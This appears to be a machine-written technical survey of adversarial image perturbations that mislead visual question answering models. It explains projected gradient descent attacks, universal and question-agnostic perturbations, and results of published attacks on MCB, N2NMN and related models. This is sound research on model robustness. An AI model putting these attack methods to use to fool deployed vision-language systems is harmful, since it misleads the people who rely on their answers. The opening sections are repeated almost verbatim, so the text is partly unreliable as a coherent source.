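# Image perturbations that mislead visual question answering whatever the question

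## How a question meets an image, and what a perturbation changes

In visual question answering (VQA), a model takes an image and a natural-language question about it and returns an answer, usually a word or a short phrase. Researchers train and score these models on large sets of photographs for which people have written questions and answers.

Like other neural networks that process images, VQA models can be misled by a perturbation, a small change to an image's pixels that stays under a stated size limit and alters the model's output. Someone with access to the model can compute such a change, and the picture still looks much the same to a person. An image classifier gives one output per image, but a VQA model's output also depends on the question, which the attacker may not know in advance.

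Suppose a street photograph shows three parked cars and a dog next to a red bicycle. Three people each ask a model a question about it: "What animal is next to the bicycle?", "What colour is the bicycle?" and "How many cars are there?" The correct answers are "dog", "red" and "3". An attacker then alters the image so that the model answers "blue" to the question about colour. Whether it still answers "dog" and "3" depends on where the model combines the question with the image, and on what the attacker designed the change to do.

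### Where the question enters

A VQA model turns both the image and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vectors that describe the image are called its features. The model then combines these features with the question, a step called fusion. Fusion can be as simple as joining two vectors end to end or multiplying them element by element.

In *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016) suspected that such simple operations miss many of the associations between words and pictures. They wanted to use the outer product, which multiplies every element of one vector by every element of the other. With 2,048 elements in each vector and 3,000 possible answers, that would need 12.5 billion weights, so they used a random projection to compress the product to 16,000 numbers. They named their model MCB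 after this method.

MCB fuses twice. A convolutional network trained to classify photographs turns the image into a grid of cells, each with its own feature vector $v_i$, while a recurrent network turns the question into a vector $q$. The model fuses each $v_i$ with $q$ and computes a relevance score $s(v_i,q)$ from the result. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and takes a weighted average of the grid:

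$$a_i=\frac{\exp s(v_i,q)}{\sum_j \exp s(v_j,q)},\qquad \hat v=\sum_i a_i v_i .$$

This weighting is called attention. For the question about colour, a well-trained model should put most of the weight on the cells that cover the bicycle. A second fusion combines $\hat v$ with $q$, and a final layer picks one of the 3,000 answers. In Fukui and colleagues' comparison, attention raised MCB's accuracy from 59.83% to 62.50%. With end-to-end joining as the fusion, it gave no gain (58.40% without, 58.36% with). The benefit of attention therefore seems to have depended on the fusion that produced the weights.

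MCB uses the same network for every question, whereas N2NMN, introduced in *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017), builds a network for each one. It first translates the question into a layout, an expression built from small modules, and then assembles those modules into a network. "How many cars are there?" might become `count(find())`. The question about the animal might become `describe(relocate(find()))`, which finds the bicycle, shifts to what is next to it, and describes that. Each module that needs words receives its own weighted mix of the words in the question.

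The modules differ in what they receive from the image. `find` compares the image features with its words and outputs an attention map over the grid. `describe` averages the features, weighted by such a map, and answers from the average. `count` receives only the map. An attacker who wants a `count` module to return the wrong number of cars therefore has to change where the model attends.

More recent systems attach an image encoder to a large language model and need a component to carry features from one to the other. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Q-Former for this purpose. Its 32 learned query vectors collect information from the image features through attention and come out as 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. A linear layer adapts these to the language model, which receives them ahead of the text. One of the encoders used in *BLIP-2* outputs 257 vectors of 1,024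 numbers each, so the Q-Former passes on a little under a tenth as many numbers as it takes in.

BLIP-2's Q-Former does not always receive the question. When Li and colleagues used BLIP-2 without further training on VQA data, as later work usually does, they appended the question after the Q-Former's 32 image vectors. Those vectors are therefore the same whether the question is about the dog, the bicycle or the cars. When they trained the model further on VQA data, they also fed the question to the Q-Former, so only the untuned version can be called question-blind.

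*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) made the question-aware arrangement standard. The words of the instruction enter the Q-Former's self-attention layers alongside the query vectors and influence what those vectors collect from the image. Removing this feature from one version of InstructBLIP lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, from 70.4% to 63.4%, and on the GQA question set from 48.4% to 45.9%. But the image encoder stays frozen and never receives the instruction, so the question affects processing only from the Q-Former onwards.

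*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA, which has no such condensing module. A single trained matrix converts the output of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, into tokens of the same size as the language model's word vectors. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a version with 576 of these image tokens, one for each patch of the picture, followed by the question's tokens. The language model itself fuses the image with the question.

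In a language model of this kind, each position can draw only on the positions before it. When the image comes before the question, everything the model computes at the 576 image positions is therefore identical for all three questions about the street, in every layer. The model combines the image and the question only at the later positions, those of the question and the answer. But Liu and colleagues put the image before or after the first question at random during training, and when the question comes first, the image positions can draw on it.

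*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, treats BLIP-2's combination of a frozen image encoder, a frozen language model and a small trainable bridge as a reusable template. The question enters no earlier in this template than it did in MCB in 2016. MCB brought in the question immediately after the image encoder, and InstructBLIP does the same.

### Computing a perturbation

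Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. An attacker can use the same method to increase the loss, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels instead. An attack like this is called white-box because it requires access to the model's parameters and gradients.

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for image classifiers. With a question $q$ added to the inputs, one step reads

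$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},q,y)\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct answer, $L$ the loss, and $\mathcal S$ the set of permitted changes.

1. Run the model on the current image and the question, and compute the loss for the correct answer.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which each value would have to move for the loss to rise.
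3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry and move every value by the fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Bring back any value that has strayed outside the permitted range (the projection $\Pi$), and repeat.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives an answer the attacker chose. For this kind of attack, $y$ becomes the chosen answer and the plus sign becomes a minus, so that the steps make that answer more likely. Taking only a single step, of size $\varepsilon$, gives the older fast gradient sign method.

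The permitted set is usually defined by a limit on how far any one value may move. A pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A limit of 8/255 means that each value may rise or fall by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A pixel on the bicycle with values (200, 40, 30) could end up anywhere from (192, 32, 22) to (208, 48, 38), which most people would see as the same red. However, all the pixels may change at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used this limit and took 20 steps of 2/255 each. Four steps in one direction reach the limit, which leaves 16 for corrections.

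Limits based on different measures of a perturbation's size cannot be compared directly. For instance, a limit on the root-mean-square change restricts the average over the image, so single pixels can change by much more than the limit.

To test how well the procedure finds the worst permitted change, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and it may not carry over to a model that also processes a question, so when an attack on a VQA model fails, a better one may still exist.

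### Why attention might confine the damage, and why it might not

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, had a reason to think VQA models might be harder to mislead than classifiers. Other researchers had just reported that perturbed images that fooled classifiers did not fool object detectors, which locate things before naming them. Attention also locates things, so if a model uses the cells over the bicycle to answer a question about its colour, changes to the cars should not affect the answer. Xu and colleagues suggested that assembling a new network for each type of question might give further protection.

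The attention formula shows how far this reasoning goes. If a perturbation changes the features by small amounts $\Delta v_i$ and the weights by $\Delta a_i$, the average that the model answers from changes by approximately

$$\Delta\hat v\approx\sum_i a_i\,\Delta v_i+\sum_i \Delta a_i\,v_i .$$

Attention limits the perturbation's effect in the sum of $a_i\,\Delta v_i$, because a cell with almost no weight contributes almost nothing, however much its features change. The sum of $\Delta a_i\,v_i$ has no such limit, because the model computes the weights from the perturbed features. A cell over the cars can therefore gain weight on the bicycle question if its altered features score highly against the words "colour" and "bicycle".

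A deeper reason for doubt is that the model often computes the features it attends to before it receives the question. MCB's grid, N2NMN's feature map, the 32 vectors of untuned BLIP-2 and LLaVA's image tokens are the same whatever the question. The encoder also mixes information across the picture, so in a deep convolutional network or a vision transformer, the features at the bicycle depend on pixels far from it. An attacker who disturbs these shared features disturbs the input to all three answers at once. A short proof shows that an encoder that never receives the question gives no protection against an attacker who can reproduce another image's features.

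This makes shared damage possible but not inevitable. When an attacker computes a perturbation for the colour question alone, the gradients pass through the attention weights for that question. The sign step then discards the size of each gradient entry, so pixels over the cars change by as much as pixels over the bicycle. The direction of each change is chosen to mislead the model on the colour question, and any effect on the count of cars is a by-product. I don't think we can tell how large that effect should be before running an experiment.

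## How a question meets an image, and what a perturbation changes

In visual question answering (VQA), a model takes an image and a natural-language question about it and returns an answer, usually a word or a short phrase. Researchers train and score these models on large sets of photographs for which people have written questions and answers.

VQA models, like other neural networks that process images, are vulnerable to perturbations. Someone with access to the model can compute a small change to an image's pixels that stays under a stated size limit and alters the model's output, while the picture looks much the same to a person. An image classifier gives one output per image, but a VQA model's output also depends on the question, which the attacker may not know in advance.

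A photograph of a street shows a brown dog on the left, a red bicycle in the middle and three parked cars on the right. Three people ask a model about it: "What animal is next to the bicycle?", "What colour is the bicycle?" and "How many cars are there?" The correct answers are "dog", "red" and "3". An attacker then alters the image until the model answers "blue" to the question about colour. Whether the model still answers "dog" and "3" depends on where it combines the question with the image, and on what the attacker designed the change to do.

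### Where the question enters

A VQA model converts the image and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The image's vectors are called its features. The model then combines these features with the question in a step called fusion, which can be as simple as joining two vectors end to end or multiplying them element by element.

Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, suspected that such plain operations miss many of the associations between words and pictures. They wanted to use the outer product, which multiplies every element of one vector by every element of the other. With 2,048 elements on each side and 3,000 possible answers, that would need 12.5 billion weights, so they compressed the product to 16,000 numbers with a random projection. They named their model MCB after this method.

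MCB fuses twice. A convolutional network trained to classify photographs turns the image into a grid of cells, each with its own feature vector $v_i$, while a recurrent network turns the question into a vector $q$. The model fuses each $v_i$ with $q$ and computes a relevance score $s(v_i,q)$ from the result. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and takes a weighted average of the grid:

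$$a_i=\frac{\exp s(v_i,q)}{\sum_j \exp s(v_j,q)},\qquad \hat v=\sum_i a_i v_i .$$

This weighting is called attention. For the question about colour, a well-trained model should put most of the weight on the cells that cover the bicycle. A second fusion combines $\hat v$ with $q$, and a final layer picks one of the 3,000 answers. In Fukui and colleagues' comparison, attention raised MCB's accuracy from 59.83% to 62.50%. It gave no gain when the fusion joined the vectors end to end (58.40% without attention, 58.36% with it), so the benefit of attention seems to have depended on the fusion that produced the weights.

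MCB uses the same network for every question, whereas N2NMN, the model in *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017), builds a network for each question. It first translates the question into a layout, an expression built from small modules, and then assembles those modules into the network. "How many cars are there?" might become `count(find())`, and the question about the animal might become `describe(relocate(find()))`, which finds the bicycle, shifts to what is next to it, and describes that. Each module that takes words as input receives its own weighted mix of the words in the question.

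The modules differ in what they receive from the image. `find` compares the image features with its words and outputs an attention map over the grid. `describe` averages the features, weighted by such a map, and answers from the average. `count` receives only the map, so an attacker who wants it to return the wrong number of cars has to change where the model attends.

More recent systems attach an image encoder to a large language model and need a component to carry features from one to the other. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Q-Former for this purpose. Its 32 learned query vectors collect information from the image features through attention and come out as 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. A linear layer adapts these to the language model, which receives them before the text. One of BLIP-2's image encoders outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which the Q-Former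 compresses to a little under a tenth as many numbers.

When Li and colleagues used BLIP-2 without further training on VQA data, they appended the question after the Q-Former's 32 image vectors. The Q-Former therefore produces the same vectors whether the question is about the dog, the bicycle or the cars. When they trained the model further on VQA data, they also fed the question to the Q-Former, so only the untuned version is question-blind.

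In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) built the question-aware arrangement into a general-purpose model. The words of the instruction enter the Q-Former's self-attention layers alongside the query vectors and influence which image features those vectors extract. Removing this feature from one version of InstructBLIP lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, from 70.4% to 63.4%, and on the GQA question set from 48.4% to 45.9%. The image encoder stays frozen and never receives the instruction, so the question affects processing only from the Q-Former onwards.

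LLaVA, the model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), has no condensing module. A single trained matrix converts the output of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, into tokens of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The version described in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) has 576 of these image tokens, one for each patch of the picture. The question's tokens follow them, and the language model itself fuses the two.

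A language model of this kind works from left to right, and each position can draw only on the positions before it. When the image comes before the question, everything the model computes at the 576 image positions is therefore the same for all three questions about the street, in every layer. Only the later question and answer positions combine the image with the question. However, Liu and colleagues randomly put the image before or after the first question during training, and when the question comes first, the image positions can draw on it.

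*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, treats BLIP-2's combination of a frozen encoder, a frozen language model and a small trainable bridge as a reusable template. The newer designs bring in the question no earlier than MCB did in 2016. InstructBLIP brings it in at the same point as MCB, immediately after the image encoder, while LLaVA and untuned BLIP-2 bring it in later.

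### Computing a perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. An attacker can use the same method but hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to increase the loss. This requires access to the model's parameters and gradients, and an attack that uses such access is called a white-box attack.

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack on image classifiers that uses gradients alone. With a question $q$ added to the inputs, one step reads

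$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},q,y)\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct answer, $L$ the loss, and $\mathcal S$ the set of permitted changes.

1. Run the model on the current image and the question, and compute the loss for the correct answer.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which each value would have to move for the loss to rise.
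3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry and move every value by the fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Bring back any value that has strayed outside the permitted range (the projection $\Pi$), and repeat.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives an answer the attacker chose. For this attack, $y$ is the chosen answer and a minus sign replaces the plus, so the steps make that answer more likely. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step as large as the limit allows.

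The permitted set is usually defined by a limit on how much each value may change. A pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A pixel on the bicycle with values (200, 40, 30) could end up anywhere between (192, 32, 22) and (208, 48, 38), which most people would call the same red. But all the pixels may change at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit with 20 steps of 2/255 each. Four steps in the same direction reach the limit, leaving 16 for corrections.

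Different kinds of limits on perturbation size are not directly comparable. A limit on the root-mean-square change, for example, restricts an average over the image, so single pixels can change by much more than the limit.

To test how well the procedure finds the worst permitted change, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and very small photographs, so it may not carry over to a model that also processes a question, and a better attack on a VQA model may still exist when one fails.

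### Why attention might confine the damage, and why it might not

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, had reason to think VQA models might be harder to mislead than classifiers. Other researchers had just reported that perturbed images which fooled classifiers did not fool object detectors, which locate things as well as name them. Attention is also a way of locating things. If the model uses the cells over the bicycle to answer a question about its colour, changes to the cars should not affect that answer. Xu and colleagues suggested that assembling a new network for each type of question might give further protection.

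The attention formula shows how far this reasoning goes. If a perturbation changes the features by small amounts $\Delta v_i$ and the weights by $\Delta a_i$, the average that the model answers from changes by approximately

$$\Delta\hat v\approx\sum_i a_i\,\Delta v_i+\sum_i \Delta a_i\,v_i .$$

Attention limits the perturbation's effect on the sum over $a_i\,\Delta v_i$, because a cell with almost no weight contributes almost nothing unless its features change enormously. The sum over $\Delta a_i\,v_i$ is not limited in this way, because the model computes the weights from the features. A cell over the cars can therefore gain weight on the bicycle question if its altered features score highly against the words "colour" and "bicycle".

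Another reason for doubt is that the features attention weighs are often computed before the question comes in. MCB's grid, N2NMN's feature map, the 32 vectors of untuned BLIP-2 and LLaVA's image tokens are the same whichever question follows. Deep convolutional networks and vision transformers also mix information across the picture, so the features at the bicycle depend on pixels far from it. An attacker who disturbs these shared features changes what all three answers are based on. A short proof shows that an encoder that never receives the question gives no protection against an attacker who can reproduce another image's features.

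This means a perturbation computed for one question can also damage the answers to others, but it won't necessarily do so. When an attacker computes a perturbation for the colour question alone, the gradients pass through the attention weights for that question. The sign step then discards the size of each gradient entry, so pixels over the cars change as much as pixels over the bicycle. The direction of each change is chosen to mislead the model about colour, and any effect on the count of cars is a by-product. Only experiments can show how large that effect is.

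### From one question to every question and image

An attacker can also pursue the wider damage directly, by raising the loss over a set of images $X$ and a set of questions $Q$ with a single perturbation $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{q\in Q}L(\theta,x+\delta,q,y_{x,q}).$$

The sizes of $X$ and $Q$ give a scale of generality.

| Perturbation | What the attacker computes it on | Where it has to work |
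|---|---|---|
| Question-specific | The street photograph and "What colour is the bicycle?" | The same photograph and question |
| Question-agnostic | The street photograph and a sample of questions | The same photograph, with questions outside the sample |
| Universal | Many photographs | Photographs the attacker has never seen |
| Doubly universal | Many photographs and many questions | New photographs with new questions |

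Some papers call question-agnostic perturbations "query-agnostic" or "cross-prompt". Transfer means success on a question, image or model for which the attacker did not compute the perturbation.

Generality has a price. One perturbation for many questions can never raise the total loss by more than a separate best perturbation for each question would:

$$\max_{\delta}\sum_{q}L(\theta,x+\delta,q,y_q)\;\le\;\sum_{q}\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,q,y_q).$$

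If the gap between the two sides is small, the answers about the dog, the bicycle and the cars probably depend on the same fragile features. A large gap would mean that each question has its own weak points, and that an attacker who doesn't know the question is much less effective.

The idea of using one perturbation for many images comes from image classification. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a fixed pattern that changes a classifier's label on most natural photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't already change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would push the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and scales the result back to the size limit.

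When computed from 10,000 images and limited to 10 levels out of 255 per pixel value, the patterns changed the label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 unseen photographs, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, still worked on more than 30% of unseen photographs for one network. Most of the misled images were given one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns doubly universal because they carried over to other networks as well as other images. In VQA, doubly universal would mean carrying over to other images and other questions, since a VQA model takes a question as input and a classifier doesn't.

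### What counts as success

Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target answer. Zhang and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, and measured how far the model's VQA score fell. This score is the standard accuracy measure on VQA v2, the second edition of the main dataset. Ten people answered each question, and in its simple form the score for a model's answer is $\min(n/3,1)$, where $n$ is the number of people who gave the same answer.

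These measures can give different results for the same answer. Suppose the attacker wants the model to say the bicycle is "blue" and it says "green". The targeted attack has failed, but the VQA score for that question has dropped to zero if no human annotator answered "green". Or suppose the attack changes the model's answer from "orange" to "pink", and both are wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues would count the changed label as a success, but the VQA score would stay the same. A targeted success rate of 60% is therefore not equivalent to a 60-point fall in VQA score, and neither can be calculated from the other.

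An answer's wording can also affect its score. MCB chooses from a fixed list, but a language model composes its answer, and "a bright red bicycle" may earn no credit where the annotators wrote "red". Li and colleagues tuned BLIP-2's output towards short answers for this reason. A perturbation that only made the model's answers longer could lower its score even if the answers were still correct.

A model can answer some questions correctly without the image because of language prior, the tendency to give the answer that usually goes with a question, whatever the image shows. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in the first VQA dataset, and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) reported that models had learned to exploit such regularities, and introduced VQA v2 to counter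 them. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so a model answering from the question alone can be right about at most one of the two. All the models tested did significantly worse on the new data. VQA v2 only partly removed the regularities, since "2" is still the answer to 27% of the "how many" questions in its training data, according to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019).

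An attack on the image cannot be expected to remove accuracy that never came from the image. If $A$ stands for accuracy, a fairer measure is the share of the image's contribution that the attack has destroyed:

$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no image}}}.$$

An attack that lowers a model's score from 75 to 45 has removed everything the image contributed if the model scores 45 with no image, but only 60% of that contribution if it scores 25 with no image. The no-image score also varies with the type of question, and is highest for yes/no questions, where a guess is often right. Zhang and colleagues report separate scores for yes/no questions, numbers and other questions, which helps account for this variation.

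A score can also fall below the floor, because false evidence can do more harm than no evidence. One way to measure the floor is to train a second model on questions alone, which gives the accuracy available from the wording. Another is to show the original model a plain grey image, which approximates that model's behaviour without visual evidence. The grey is still visual input, though, so the model may well answer that the bicycle is grey.

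## Attacks on attention-based and modular models with the question fixed

Xu and colleagues believed they were the first to attack models that combine vision with language. They chose MCB, which answers every question with the same network, and N2NMN, which assembles a network for each question, to see whether attention or a modular structure would resist the attacks. MCB had won the 2016 VQA challenge, and N2NMN was about as accurate. In every test, the attacker had full access to the model, knew the question and picked the wrong answer in advance. The attacker made a separate perturbation for each combination of image, question and target answer.

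### An objective with three terms

Projected gradient descent keeps a perturbation within its limit by clipping the image after every step. Xu and colleagues instead wrote the limit into the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\xi=L(x^*,q,y^t)+\lambda_1\,\mathbf 1[y^p\neq y^t]\,\big(\tau-L(x^*,q,y^p)\big)+\lambda_2\max\big(0,\;d(x^*,x)-B+\epsilon\big).$$

Here $x^*$ is the altered image, $y^t$ is the target answer and $y^p$ is the model's current answer. The loss $L$ for an answer is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to it. The distance $d$ is the root-mean-square difference between the original and altered images on the 0–255 pixel scale, and $B$ is the bound on $d$.

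Minimizing the first term raises the probability of the target answer. If the attacker wants the model to call the red bicycle "blue", this term shrinks as the probability of "blue" grows.

The second term subtracts the loss for the model's current answer, $y^p$, so minimising the objective makes "red" less likely. The algorithm looks up the model's answer again at every step. If "green" overtakes "red", the next step makes "green" less likely, and once the model answers "blue" the term disappears. The constant $\tau$, the logarithm of the number of possible answers, keeps the term from becoming negative. With $\lambda_1=1$, the value Xu and colleagues used, the first two terms add up to a constant plus the logarithm of the current answer's probability divided by the target's. If the model gives "red" 90% and "blue" 1%, this ratio starts at 90, and the attack has to bring it below one.

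The third term penalises distance, but only near or beyond the bound. With $B=20$ and $\epsilon=2$, an image that differs from the original by less than 18 levels incurs no penalty, because Xu and colleagues saw no point in shrinking a change that was already small enough. The attack they used for comparison, which Carlini and Wagner developed for image classifiers, penalises any distance, so it makes the change smaller but loses some confidence in the target answer.

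They also proved that the penalty can keep the objective's minimum within the distance bound, as a hard limit would. An image outside the bound has a distance penalty of at least $\lambda_2\epsilon=20$, because $\lambda_2$ is 10. The unaltered photograph has no distance penalty, and its other two terms total at most its loss for the target answer plus $\tau$, where $\tau$ is about 8 for 3,000 answers. If that loss is below 12, the unaltered photograph has a lower objective than any image outside the bound, so the minimum must lie inside. A loss below 12 means that the model gives the target answer a probability of more than about six in a million. The proof applies only to the minimum, which the algorithm may not find.

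The algorithm starts from a random point near the photograph and takes between 50 and 1,000 steps, stopping once the model gives the target answer. It keeps the best result from several starts. The average distance was below 10. Many later attacks limit the change in each pixel value to 8/255, which keeps the root-mean-square change from exceeding 8. Xu and colleagues therefore allowed more overall change than those attacks do, although they found the altered images hard to tell from the originals.

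### How often the attack reached its target

Xu and colleagues ran the attack on four sets of cases and counted only exact matches with the target answer as successes.

| Cases | Attacks on each model | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked: both models answered correctly, and the target was plausible but wrong | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 6,000 question-answer pairs on each of 5 images | 30,000 | 94.7–95.2%, depending on the image | 94.3–96.2%, depending on the image |
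| 10 question-answer pairs on each of 5,000 images | 50,000 | 9 pairs from every image, 1 from none | 9 pairs from every image, 1 from none |
| 100 questions with answers of the wrong type, on each of 5 images | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

The 100 hand-picked cases are the most direct test of attention. Both models had answered these questions correctly, so their attention had presumably worked, yet the attack changed every answer. In almost all cases, the models gave the target answer a probability above 0.7. N2NMN's confidence was slightly lower than MCB's, which is the only sign in this set that assembling a network for each question helped.

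The 30,000 cases are weaker evidence about attention than one might expect from their number. Half of the pairs came from the most frequent questions in the training data and half from the rarest, and Xu and colleagues combined them with the five images at random. Many questions were therefore about things the picture did not show, and had no correct answer for attention to protect. For one photograph, MCB answered "tennis" when asked why the man was wearing a head covering, even before any attack.

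Some of the successes may also have needed no attack. Xu and colleagues do not describe removing cases in which the model already gave the target answer, and one of the ten question-target pairs they tried on 5,000 images was "Is it raining?" with the target "no". But exact matching lowered the success rate by counting answers close to the target as failures. Both models answered "left" when the target was "to left", and N2NMN once answered "military" when the target was "navy".

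Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded nearly as often on the same 30,000 cases, within one percentage point for every image. The models were therefore vulnerable even without the new objective, which mainly raised their confidence in the target answer.

In tests on 5,000 images, whether an attack succeeded depended on the model and the target question-answer pair, and hardly at all on the image. For both models, the attack succeeded on every image for nine of the ten pairs and on none for the remaining pair. It never made MCB answer "playing wii" to a question about why a girl was standing in the middle of a room with an object in each hand, and it never made N2NMN answer "japan" to "Who manufactured this plane?" Each of these pairs worked on the other model.

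### Answers that the question rules out

Xu and colleagues suspected that the failures came from language prior, and they built the fourth set of cases to test this. They took 100 questions beginning "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" or "Where" and gave each a target answer that suits a different type of question. For example, the target might be "silver" when the question asks how many cars there are. Over 500 attempts on each model, the success rate fell to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN. Carlini and Wagner's attack did slightly worse, at 6.8% and 3.8%.

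The perturbation changes only the image, so the model still receives the original question. In training, the final layer learned to associate questions beginning "How many" with numbers. For the model to answer "silver" instead, the altered image features would have to outweigh what it has learned about such questions, and within the size limit they rarely can.

To find out which answers an attacker could force, Xu and colleagues asked each model "What sport is this?" about 5,000 ordinary photographs. They then tried to force each answer on a single image. They succeeded with every answer that the model had given at least once, and the more frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities. This test used only one question and one image, but it fits the larger results, in which rare answers were harder targets than common ones. An attacker seems able to make a model treat an image as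 a different photograph, and is therefore limited to answers that some photograph would produce.

N2NMN gave fewer different answers to the sport question than MCB did. Xu and colleagues thought that N2NMN's question-specific modules filter out irrelevant answers, while an unusual picture can lead MCB's single network to answers less related to the question. Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, found another sign of how much N2NMN relies on the question. When they replaced the image with an all-black one in 5,208 image-question pairs from VQA v2, N2NMN gave the same answer as before for 1,707 pairs, almost a third.

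The training data make this more likely. *On the Flip Side* (2018) reports that "yes" was correct for 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a" in the first VQA dataset, from which Xu and colleagues took their questions. A model trained on such data should be easier to push towards "yes" than "no" on these questions.

A targeted attack that fails can still displace the correct answer. In one failed attack on MCB, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target was "partly". The model's five most probable answers after the attack were "yes", "middle", "on wall", "left" and "background", each with a probability below 5%. None of them was an animal, so the attack would have succeeded under an untargeted criterion, provided that the model had given a sensible answer before.

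The 7.8% and 4.6% therefore measure only how often an attacker can force an answer of the wrong type. Xu and colleagues did not report how often the models kept their original answers in these 500 attempts. A model that ignored the image would do perfectly on this test, since it would never answer a counting question with a colour. An attacker who cannot make the model answer "silver" for the street photograph may still be able to make it count seven cars.

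### What happened to the attention maps

For three of the hand-picked images, Xu and colleagues showed where each model attended before and after the attack. In one, both models attended to a stop sign and answered correctly before the attack. Afterward, they attended to a street sign and identified it as a one-way sign, perhaps because both kinds of sign are long rectangular metal plates. In another, attention moved from rail tracks to the windows of a train, which look like those of a bus. Xu and colleagues concluded that the attack misled both the attention and the classification that follows it.

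This evidence is qualitative. Three images cannot show how often attention moves, and an attention map cannot show whether the movement caused the wrong answer. The altered features might have produced the wrong answer even if the attention weights had not changed. Xu and colleagues did not test this, which they could have done by combining the original weights with the altered features, then the altered weights with the original features, and seeing which combination gives the wrong answer.

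Xu and colleagues also attacked DenseCap, which finds regions in a photograph and writes a caption for each. They designed the attack to change the captions while keeping the regions fixed, and it shows that a model can locate the right regions and still describe them wrongly. In one test on 1,000 images with 5 target captions each, all but 17 of the 5,000 attacks put at least one caption close to the target among the model's top five. In one image, DenseCap still found the plates but captioned each one as a window on a building. DenseCap does not answer questions, but its failure corresponds to the part of the attention formula where the weights stay fixed and the features they multiply change.

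### Attention as a guide for the attacker

An attacker can also use attention maps to find where a change to the image will most mislead the model. Sharma, Kalra and colleagues (2018) did this in *Attend and Attack* against Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, a VQA model that weights a grid of image features much as MCB does.

The method trains a second network to produce perturbations. The VQA model processes the image and question and computes its attention weights. The second network takes the image features, weighted by this attention, and expands them through four layers into a perturbation the size of the image. Training changes only the second network, using a loss that rewards wrong answers and penalises the amount of noise. Once trained, the network can produce a perturbation for a new image and question without a separate search.

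The attack was untargeted and lowered the model's accuracy from 61.1% to 33.4%. The best standard method, an iterated fast gradient sign method, lowered accuracy to 40.8%. In an example with a vase of roses, the noise was concentrated on the region the model was attending to, and the answer changed to "sunflower".

Sharma and colleagues took these results as support for guiding the attack with attention, but they did not train the same network without the attention weights, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The noise figures are also hard to interpret. They report a mean squared change of 0.0048 for their attack, with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 18 levels out of 255. For the fast gradient methods they report about 0.68, which on that scale would be about 210 levels and would leave little of the photograph.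 Perhaps those figures use another scale, or those methods were badly tuned.

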